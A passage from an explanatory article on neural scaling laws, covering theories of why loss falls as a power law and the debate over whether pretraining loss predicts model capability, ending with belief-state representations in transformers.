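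The exact sum lies between the area from n onwards and the area from n + 1 onwards, so the relative error vanishes as n grows. With a = 0.5, u = 4 nats and v = 1 nat, the loss falls as follows:

| Skills learned | Tokens whose skill is missing | Loss (nats) | Loss above v (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.6% | 1.709 | 0.709 |
| 100 | 7.6% | 1.229 | 0.229 |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 1.073 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 1.023 | 0.023 |

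Each tenfold increase in skills divides the last column by about 3.16, the square root of ten.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for model size is a. For data, suppose a model needs to see a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it. The rarest skill it can learn from D tokens is the one for which D × p(n) equals that number, so n grows as D^(1/(1+a)) and the excess loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). The exponent for data should therefore be smaller than the exponent for parameters, but in the refitted Chinchilla constants it is slightly larger. An exponent of 0.348 for parameters implies 0.258 for data, and the refit gives 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern across published results, where the quantization model can predict exponents for parameters accurately but usually underestimates those for training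 steps. In the paper's alternative, the "Domino" model, learning one skill triggers learning of the next, and the two exponents are equal.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data that met its assumptions. The data mixed 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. In small networks, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, at a different scale for each subtask, while the average loss followed a smooth power law.

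The results on real text were less clear. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about ten million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They suggest that tokens of the second kind depend on several skills at once, but concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. More recent work, cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), split the loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that don't show in the average.

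Michaud and colleagues also tried to measure the frequencies of the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped the tokens whose losses would respond similarly to a change in the model's parameters. One group consisted of tokens that continued a sequence of numbers. On a logarithmic plot of group size against rank, the slope was about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 they expected from their fitted exponent of 0.083. With an irreducible loss in the fit, the exponent would nearly double and the expected slope would be closer to −1.15. This closer match means little, because they put the uncertainty of the slope at 0.2 or more.

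In this theory, parameters and data both limit the same number n, so the benefit of a larger model should depend on how much distinct text is available, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. Videau and colleagues measured an interaction of this kind, finding that extra text helps larger models more.

If the quantization model is right, a lower loss means that a language model has learned more about its data, but the theory doesn't restrict what it learns. Knowing that an opening bracket needs a closing one and knowing how a pump works would both count as skills, and the model would first learn whichever helps more often.

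### Fitting many features into few dimensions

A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but its activations at each layer are lists of at most a few thousand numbers. The model can still give every token or concept its own direction if the directions overlap, which is called superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how superposition affects the loss. They trained a small network to compress lists of features into m dimensions and then reconstruct them. They adjusted the degree of superposition through weight decay, which shrinks or enlarges the weights during training.

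With weak superposition, the network represents about the m most frequent features and ignores the rest. The loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, so if the kth most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), the loss is proportional to m^−a. This is the same sum as in the quantization model, with features in place of skills. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

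With strong superposition, the network represents all the features, and the loss comes from interference between their overlapping directions. When the number of directions is much larger than the width m, their average squared overlap cannot be much lower than 1/m. For 50,000 unit vectors, the minimum is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. Doubling the width roughly halves the interference, so the loss falls as 1/m. In the experiments, this held whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line, as long as they were not too uneven.

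Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps in the matrix that turns activations into token scores fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. After allowing for a constant, the loss fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The exponent for the Chinchilla models is similar. Their parameter count grows as m^2.52, and multiplying 2.52 by the refitted exponent of 0.35 gives 0.88. This agreement is suggestive but indirect, because the small network has no transformer layers and wider language models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues therefore have to assume that the loss from processing shrinks at a similar rate to the loss from overlap.

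Under the strong form of superposition, a wider network can reach lower loss without learning new features. It represents the same features as a narrow network, but with less overlap between them. Liu and colleagues add that language models with equal loss but different degrees of superposition may differ in abilities such as reasoning.

### Using words from further back

The dimension of a manifold and a complete list of skills are hard to measure in real text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the exponent for data from two statistics of the text. The prediction is for models that are large enough and trained for long enough that only the amount of data limits them. It assumes that more data helps mainly by letting a model use words from further back.

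The correlation between tokens n positions apart weakens with distance, roughly as n^−δ. A sample of D tokens contains random noise proportional to D^(−1/2), which drowns out the correlations beyond a certain distance. Setting n^−δ equal to D^(−1/2) gives the furthest distance at which a model can still detect them:

n* ∝ D^(1/(2δ))

Knowing more of the preceding text also makes the next token less uncertain. The entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens approaches its final value as n^−γ. A model that makes good use of n* tokens and no others therefore has:

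excess loss ∝ (n*)^−γ ∝ D^(−γ/(2δ))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and δ for TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Text | γ | δ | Predicted exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, then, doubling the useful context takes about 3.4 times as much text and lowers the excess loss by about 20 percent.

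Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on samples of different sizes, and the slopes of the loss curves agreed with the predictions within the margins of error. In a more detailed test, they took the separate curves of loss against data for each number of preceding tokens and rescaled them using γ and δ. The curves fell approximately on top of one another, as the theory predicted. No earlier theory had so closely predicted an exponent for language models trained on real text.

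The prediction is not fully independent of the models, because the entropies cannot be counted directly and γ is instead estimated from the losses of trained models. Several architectures did give consistent values. Cagnetta and colleagues also rescaled the losses without subtracting a constant, so the agreement may hold only over the range they measured. That range is short, since the useful context in their experiments reached a few tens of tokens and current models accept more than 100,000.

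Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad class of deep architectures may have the same exponent when trained on the same text. If so, the exponent would describe how far dependencies reach in the text, and we could infer little from it about how any particular network represents them.

### Scaling laws from random walks

The quantization model and Cagnetta's theory both trace the power law in the loss to power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on data without power laws. They placed about 53,000 links at random among 8,192 points, giving each point about 13 neighbours, and generated sequences by moving repeatedly from the current point to one of its neighbours, each equally likely. In these sequences, all points occur about equally often, and correlations between steps decay exponentially with distance.

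The loss still fell as a power law towards a constant, with an average exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted these results better than exponential curves, with about 7 times less squared error for parameters and 24 times less for data. The quantization model does not predict this, because if each possible step counts as a skill, the skills are about equally common and the loss should fall in a straight line as a model learns them. Cagnetta's mechanism does not apply either, because only the current point affects the next one, so a longer context does not help. A power law in the data is therefore only one way to get a power law in the loss.

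The obvious method for this task is to count how often each step occurs, and a table of counts has a scaling law too. Take D samples from a distribution with V possible outcomes. The observed frequency of an outcome with probability π has a variance of π(1 − π)/D. For small errors, the divergence is half the squared error divided by π, added up over the outcomes:

excess loss ≈ Σ π(1 − π)/(2πD) = Σ (1 − π)/(2D) = (V − 1)/(2D)

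The exponent is exactly 1, and the only thing learned is a list of frequencies. The transformers' exponent was 0.75, so they improved more slowly with data than counting would. Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that training finds low-loss solutions more easily in larger networks, or that power laws develop in the activations even when the data has none, but they tested neither idea.

They also trained two-layer transformers on sequences that resemble language more and more closely. A bigram model, which chooses each word by looking only at the one before it, produced the simplest of the artificial texts:

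| Training sequences | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk on the graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from a bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Richer sequences gave flatter curves, so the exponents carry information about the data, but that information is hard to isolate. A smaller random graph, with 1,000 points and 5,000 links, gave exponents of 0.67 and 0.68, although it has the same kind of structure as the larger one. The results on graphs also depended on careful tuning. Barkeshli and colleagues raise the possibility that using the best training method for each model size would remove the power law in parameters, because small models could often represent a better solution than the one training finds.

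### Scaling laws without learned features

Transformers trained on random walks still develop their own internal representations, but Bahri and colleagues also studied models that cannot. They used the outputs of a randomly initialised network as fixed features and trained only a final layer that computes a weighted sum of them. Suppose such features are rotated into uncorrelated directions and ranked by variance. If the variance of direction k is proportional to k^−(1+a), the loss falls as N^−a with the number of features N and as D^−a with the number of examples D. In experiments on images of handwritten digits, these models showed such power laws, as well as an exponent of 1 for whichever resource was already plentiful. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) explains that the two kinds of exponent occur together, with the scarce resource's exponent depending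 on the data and the model and the plentiful one's always equal to 1.

Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, use a related model in which the targets contain noise. Stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights, makes the model less sensitive to noise but pulls it away from the true function. If the variance of direction k is proportional to k^−b (the paper prints the exponent as −1/b, but its calculation requires −b), a penalty of strength r adds an error proportional to r^(2s) and leaves noise proportional to r^(−1/b)/D. The number s describes how smooth the true function is. Choosing r to balance the two gives:

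excess loss ∝ D^(−2s/(2s + 1/b))

For s = 0.5 and b = 2, the exponent is 2/3. Bi and Calhoun call 1/b the redundancy of the data and argue that it also governs scaling in transformers, but their argument for transformers assumes the power law in the variances. They also find that re-encoding the features with an invertible linear map leaves the exponent unchanged, and simulated learning curves with and without such maps nearly coincided. The exponent would therefore be the same whether an encoding gave each cause in the data its own coordinate or mixed them all together.

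The example closest to language is a bigram model by Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*. They assign each word a random vector of m numbers that never changes, and train only the map from these vectors to predictions of the next word. They then compare its squared error with that of an unrestricted table of word pairs. With ample data, the gap between the two is proportional to m × ν, where ν is the solution of:

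m = Σ p(k) / (p(k) + ν)

Words much more frequent than ν each add about 1 to this sum, and much rarer words add almost nothing, so ν is roughly the frequency of the m-th most common word. If the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), the gap is proportional to m × m^−(1+a) = m^−a. The quantization model gives the same law, but here the vectors contain no information about the words. A wider model has a lower loss because it can fit separate predictions for more of the common words.

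This result has limits as an account of real language models. The pure power law requires *a* to be positive, but in the two collections of text that Enoch and Dohmatob used, word frequencies fall with an exponent of about 0.94, which makes *a* slightly negative. Their theory gives other formulas for that case, and those are the ones that matched the experiments. The result also concerns squared error on the training pairs instead of next-token loss on new text. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that models with fixed features would scale much worse on language than deep networks do, because the number of possible contexts grows very rapidly with length. A steep enough curve might therefore rule out some models that learn no features.

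Skills, features in weak superposition, directions in a random network and words with random vectors all lead to the exponent a, because in each case a model handles the most important items first and the loss comes from the remaining tail. A fitted curve can therefore be used to estimate a, but not to identify the items.

### Rare tasks in larger models

We need other measurements to find out what a larger model has learned. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) began with small networks that learn 32 regression tasks at once, each depending on several features. They prove that the best network of width m keeps the m features with the highest product of task frequency and variance. Narrow networks therefore leave out the features of rare tasks, even when they could learn any one of those tasks on its own.

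Each example of a rare task moves the network slightly towards learning the feature that task needs. In a narrow network, updates from common tasks undo this change before the next rare example arrives. A wide network has already fitted the common tasks well, so their updates are weak and it keeps the rare feature. Huang and colleagues showed this by withholding a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned the task from each batch and then lost it, while wide ones retained much of what they had learned and improved with later batches.

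They repeated the study with OLMo language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into ordinary text: comparing two tokens according to a hidden ordering of 100 arbitrary tokens, and modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Larger models learned both tasks from fewer examples and could answer questions they had not seen in training. Their activations also contained more of the tasks' structure, such as a single direction along which the 100 tokens lay in their hidden order.

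In this experiment larger models did learn more about the process that produced the data, since the hidden ordering was part of that process. Huang and colleagues present their mechanism as one contribution to scaling among several, and they tested only two simple tasks. They knew what structure to look for because they had put it there, and they found it by testing the models on unseen questions and examining their activations. Learning the ordering would hardly have changed the average loss. In their comparison of model sizes, the ordering task appeared about 2.4 times per million tokens, so even saving a full nat on every answer would lower the loss by only 0.0000024 nats per token.

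## How well does loss predict what a model can do?

Models with much lower next-token loss are generally more capable. Loss predicts capability less well when models have similar losses. It is even less reliable for any single task, because it is an average over a whole test text. Training after pretraining also adds abilities that the pretraining loss cannot reflect. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves for their own models, and the debate that followed produced much of the evidence on how far loss and ability can diverge.

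### OpenAI's case for loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a shared measure of progress. In his view, most of the many techniques AI companies use harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Tracking how good the compressors are should then reveal more about where AI is heading than tracking the techniques.

Computer code shows why it is plausible that loss predicts what a model can do. A model that knows only the grammar of a programming language can predict brackets and keywords. To predict which variable a function returns, it helps to follow what the function computes, and to predict an error message, it helps to know what can go wrong. Each of these abilities lowers the loss a little, so the loss can reflect progress in all of them, including abilities that nobody has written a test for. But learning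 a company's naming conventions also lowers the loss, so a lower loss alone doesn't show which of these things a model has learned.

Pachocki's figures are losses on OpenAI's own code, which the company held out of training. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Recent models score below 0.8, and Pachocki mentions mathematical results from an unnamed model at about 0.76. If these are nats per token, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rose from 37 percent at 0.99 to 47 percent at 0.76. Over a file of 1,000 tokens, that increase makes the actual text about 10¹⁰⁰ times more probable.

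According to Aubard, Pachocki concedes that losses are hard to compare between companies that test on different data, that the measure does not capture gains from reasoning while a model is in use, and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code. Pachocki also extrapolates to losses of 0.68 to 0.70 but admits not knowing what abilities might appear there, which is the most serious of these limitations. Mowshowitz quotes a similar remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

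### Why a curve over time is not a scaling law

Cotra and Denain, with a colleague at the AI evaluation organisation METR, analysed the loss values for the 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. They fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. It would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the new rate and in nearly three years at the old one. The steeper line covers less than a year, so its slope is an unreliable basis for a long forecast.

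A scaling law holds only for a fixed architecture, data mixture and training recipe. OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, and the company could change all three from one model to the next. Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against training compute, and gives the share of code in the training text as one thing developers still adjust. A larger share of code could lower the loss on OpenAI's code without any increase in scale.

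The shape of the curve also differs from what a scaling law would predict. If developers divide compute between parameters and data in the best proportion, Hoffmann's formula makes the excess loss proportional to:

C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^−0.178

The exponent uses the refitted constants. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the excess shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the fall in nats becomes smaller over time. OpenAI's curve became steeper. The table shows how fast compute would have to grow to cause each rate of decline with an unchanged recipe, starting from a loss of 0.9. The answer depends on the irreducible loss of the code, so the table tries two values:

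| Assumed irreducible loss | Excess loss at the start | Yearly compute growth for a fall of 0.022 | Yearly compute growth for a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5-fold | 61-fold |

These figures are rough because Hoffmann's constants describe general text and an older model design. Still, they suggest that something besides compute contributed to the change, such as better methods or training data closer to the test data. Measurement error may also have contributed. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

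A trend over time supports a forecast only if whatever drove the trend continues, and OpenAI's chart does not show what drove it.

### Equal losses and unequal scores

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied to Pachocki in December. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to using loss as the basis for a limit on AI development, partly because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning.

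Kaplan supports this with models that have nearly the same loss but different scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores of four OpenAI models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, adds their approximate losses and the scores of three versions of Claude Sonnet. The last column of the table comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose public index combines many benchmarks into one scale:

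| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal across the three | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal across the three | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal across the three | 140 | 141.8 |

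"Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is an informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only losses from the same company are comparable.

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but differ by about 15 points on Anthropic's index. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, largely through reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores below both reasoning models. A limit based on loss would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Epoch's 90 percent intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be benchmark noise.

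Kaplan chose these models as counterexamples, and most of them come from a period of less than a year, but the pattern is similar over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, Epoch's score rose from 126.2 for the first release of GPT-4 to 153.3 for GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also thinks GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, yet Epoch scores them at 137.6 and 158.7. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

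Loss and ability also accelerated at different times. The best scores on Epoch's index have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason before answering. At OpenAI, loss began to fall faster only about 17 months later. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI notes that around the time ability accelerated, developers used more reinforcement learning, used more compute to run models, and had models write out their reasoning before answering. One index, built from the programming test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test allows only five attempts and no external tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

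The loss can also rise without any decline in ability. Kaplan warns that a company could adjust its training to make its reported loss worse while barely reducing the model's usefulness. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing Z, so its loss is infinite on text containing such a token, but it could still be very capable. Kaplan also expects a limit on loss alone to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour.

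### Improvement at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated how much open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download, improve without any change in loss. The sample consists of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They have between 8 billion and one trillion parameters, and in each case the base model, the version before later training, is also public. Ivanov measured the losses of the base models on text written after all of them had finished training, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula:

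score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The score is the finished model's result on Epoch's index, and *c* is the yearly change in score for models with equal loss. Ivanov estimated *c* at 6.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Over the sample's 18 months, that is about 10 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3.

Ivanov used Epoch's method to measure how fast the best open-weight reasoning models improved overall, and got 13.3 points a year. The 6.9 figure is 52 percent of that, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent, so about half of the progress would have continued if loss had stayed the same. Ivanov infers that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading closed models.

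The formula explains 90 percent of the variation in scores, but it uses both loss and release date, so this figure does not show how well loss alone predicts scores. Release date is also a proxy for everything else that improved over the period, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and closer attention to the benchmarks in the index. If a cap took effect, companies would put more effort into these other methods, and scores at a given loss could rise faster than they did in the sample. Ivanov acknowledges both this problem and the uncertainty about closed models.

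One criticism of OpenAI's chart is that newer models train on more code, so measuring loss on code might exaggerate their general improvement. Ivanov addressed this by calculating losses on three mixtures of data, consisting of web text, code and miscellaneous material. The choice of mixture made little difference to the estimate, although losses on the individual datasets within the mixtures did not always agree as closely.

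### When loss orders models well

Loss predicts what models can do more reliably when the models differ little in other ways. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same data. Models with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, and then they improved.

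*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared about 30 public models from different companies and found a correlation of around −0.95 between average benchmark scores and bits per character on text from the same subject area. Averaging over benchmarks strengthens the correlation because a model's unusual strengths and weaknesses on single tasks partly cancel out. The models also covered a wide range of losses and predated the rise of reasoning models. A relation that holds across such a range can still fail to rank models with similar losses, such as o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, which differ by less than 0.03 nats.

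### Forecasting single tasks

Developers often want to know how a planned model will do on a particular task. The usual method has two steps. A scaling law predicts the loss from the compute budget, and a second curve, fitted to smaller models, converts the loss into accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, by Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), gives the common form of the second curve, a logistic function:

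accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

L is the average loss, b is the accuracy that guessing would achieve, and a is the largest possible improvement over guessing. The curve is steepest at the loss L₀, and k determines how steep it is there. For a made-up multiple-choice task with four options, let b = 0.25, a = 0.60, L₀ = 2.5 and k = −6:

| Average loss (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | 26.6% |
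| 2.8 | 33.5% |
| 2.5 | 55.0% |
| 2.2 | 76.5% |
| 1.9 | 83.4% |

Loss falls by 0.3 nats from each row to the next, but accuracy rises by anywhere from 7 to more than 21 percentage points. A developer whose largest model has a loss of 2.8 has seen only the flat start of the curve. Several combinations of constants would fit that part equally well but give very different forecasts.

Many tasks do not follow such a curve. Hu and colleagues point out that accuracy rises steadily with scale on some tasks but levels off or falls on others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing results and found predictable scaling in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the trend completely.

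Average loss is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, partly because it discards information about individual tokens. Suppose one model has a loss of 1 nat on every token, while another has 0.1 nats on half the tokens and 1.9 on the rest, so both average 1 nat. The first model gives every correct token a probability of 37 percent, and the second gives 90 percent to half of them and 15 percent to the others. If a task depends mostly on the tokens the second model predicts well, that model will probably do much better.

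Hu and colleagues tested whether this lost information helps with forecasts. They trained a small network, NeuNeu, to predict how a language model's accuracy will change during training. Its inputs are the accuracies measured so far, the amount of compute between measurements, and the probabilities the language model assigns to 256,000 tokens of web text. They trained it on records of 144 pretraining runs, which combined six model sizes from 90 million to one billion parameters with 24 datasets. The records cover 66 tasks.

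Hu and colleagues then used NeuNeu to predict accuracies in new training runs, given those from the first fifth of each run. Its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the logistic curves. It also ranked competing training configurations correctly 76.6 percent of the time, compared with about 64 percent for the logistic curves. The error comparison favored the logistic curves because their forecasts used the true future loss, which a developer would also have to predict.

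To isolate the value of the token probabilities, Hu and colleagues also trained one version of the network that received only average probabilities and another that received no information about loss. Averaging their published errors over ten benchmarks, with equal weight for each, gives:

| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Always predict the task's average accuracy | 5.5 |
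| Logistic curve from the true average loss | 3.6 |
| Network with past accuracies and average probabilities | 2.8 |
| Network with past accuracies only | 2.1 |
| NeuNeu, with past accuracies and token probabilities | 1.8 |

Most of NeuNeu's improvement over the logistic curve comes from using past accuracies. A network given only a model's past accuracies on a task made better forecasts than one also given the model's average losses. NeuNeu outperformed both networks, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that the spread of token losses contains useful information. It beat the network given only past accuracies on all ten benchmarks, but by a small margin on several.

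Curves that convert loss into accuracy also transfer poorly between families of models. Hu and colleagues fitted the logistic curves to one set of models, then tested them on Pythia models and on OLMo-Hybrid, which is only partly a transformer. The errors were about four times as large as on new runs of the same kind as those used for fitting. The same average loss therefore corresponded to different accuracies in different families, even before any reinforcement learning.

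### More pretraining can make later training less effective

A lower loss does not always give later training a better starting point. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After both received instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good answers, the version with more pretraining was more than 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks.

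Springer and colleagues attribute this to the network becoming more sensitive as pretraining continues, so that the same change to its parameters does more damage to what it has learned. Adding random noise to the parameters had a similar effect, so the problem is not specific to instruction tuning. The two stages they compared were at 2,300 and 3,000 tokens per parameter, far beyond the 20 used for Chinchilla. Larger models trained on less text per parameter may not have the problem. But the result shows that later training can reverse even the ranking of two models, so a developer who chooses the base model with the lower loss may end up with the worse product.

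### Skills and the representations behind them

When later training raises a model's scores, it is unclear how much the model's representations have changed. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as letting the model access it. On this account, the base model behind o1 already represented much of what o1 needed to solve harder problems, and reinforcement learning taught the model to use it. Alternatively, reinforcement learning might have built new internal procedures. Both accounts fit a pretraining loss of 0.904 and a score of 142.5.

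The same uncertainty affects skills learned in pretraining. One model could memorise all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100, while another might learn to add digits and carry. If both are equally confident in each correct answer, they will have the same accuracy and the same loss on these sums, even token by token. Sums of larger numbers would probably distinguish them, because the first model would not have memorised those answers. But correct answers to the larger sums would not show whether the second model adds digit by digit or reaches the total in some other way.

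## What does perfect prediction force a model to represent?

The strongest argument that a falling loss brings a model closer to its source starts from the limit of zero excess loss, where the model's probabilities equal the source's in every context that occurs. If a fact about the source shows in the earlier text and changes what comes next, it must also change the model's output, so the model has to infer that fact from the text.

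Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, illustrates this idea with a detective story. On the last page the detective announces who did it, and the next token is the culprit's name. A model that has learned only the style of detective stories can spread its probability over the suspects, but a model has to follow the clues to put nearly all of its probability on the culprit. In 2023 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) quote this remark in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* as a natural but informal intuition. Pachocki's argument from compression relies on the same intuition.

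### Histories with different futures

Computational mechanics makes part of the intuition exact. The theory grew out of methods for identifying chaotic dynamics in turbulent fluids (*The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, 2017). *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) sorts all the histories a source can produce into groups, putting two histories in the same group if they give the same probabilities for all future sequences of any length. These groups are called causal states.

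Suppose a predictor keeps only a summary of the past, and two histories that give the future different probabilities have the same summary. The best available prediction is then a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities. The entropy of a weighted average of different distributions is higher than the weighted average of their entropies, so merging the two histories makes the future more uncertain than it would be if they were kept separate. A perfect summary, meaning one that predicts as well as the full history, therefore never merges histories from different causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield call this result the Refinement Lemma. They also prove that no perfect summary needs less memory than the causal states, and that any perfect summary with equally little memory is the same grouping under different names. Neither result covers histories of probability zero, on which two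 perfect predictors may disagree.

Training scores a model only on the next token, but predicting every token well can require the model to keep information that matters only for later ones. Shai and colleagues describe a source that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. A reader who joins at an unknown point and sees 01 can tell that a random digit comes next. A reader who sees 10 cannot tell which digit was random. If it was the 1, the next digit is 1, and if it was the 0, the next digit is 0. Both readers should therefore give even odds. But if the next digit is a 1, the first reader should be certain that a 0 follows, while the second should again give even odds. A predictor that had stored 01 and 10 identically would get at least one of these predictions wrong.

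This argument applies directly to a network like an LSTM, which carries information about the past only in its memory. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it could work out the difference later. Shai and colleagues therefore treat it as a hypothesis that transformers keep, at each position, all the information about the future.

A model could also satisfy the lemma simply by storing the complete text. It would then never merge two histories, even if it had inferred nothing from the text. Only a predictor with as little memory as possible has to use the causal states, and the loss does not penalise memory.

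### A coin with a hidden bias

A coin with a changing bias illustrates what a perfect predictor has to calculate. The coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, is always either 0.9 or 0.1. After each toss, the bias switches to the other value with probability 0.1. An observer sees the tosses but not the bias.

Let b be the probability that the coin currently favours heads. This is the observer's belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states of the source given what the observer has seen. With even odds at the start, b = 0.5. If the first toss is a head, Bayes' rule gives:

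b = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The bias may then switch, which moves the belief to:

b = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The probability that the next toss is a head is therefore:

0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

Repeating these steps gives the beliefs after longer histories:

| Tosses so far | Belief after the last toss | Belief after the possible switch | Probability of heads next |
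|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| H | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.756 |
| HH | 0.976 | 0.881 | 0.805 |
| HHT | 0.451 | 0.461 | 0.469 |
| HTH | 0.840 | 0.772 | 0.718 |
| THH | 0.939 | 0.851 | 0.781 |

The last three histories each contain two heads and a tail but give different forecasts, so counting heads is not enough. A perfect predictor needs the belief or something equivalent to it, such as the odds that the coin favours heads. The coin has only two hidden states, but the number of possible beliefs is unlimited, so predicting this source takes much more memory than simulating it. In an unbroken run of heads, for example, the belief keeps rising towards about 0.889 and never repeats.

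### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers form such beliefs when trained only to predict the next token. Their main source, Mess3, has three hidden states, each with its own letter. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's letter with probability 0.85 or each of the other two letters with probability 0.075. The transformer had four layers, read up to ten letters and never saw the hidden states.

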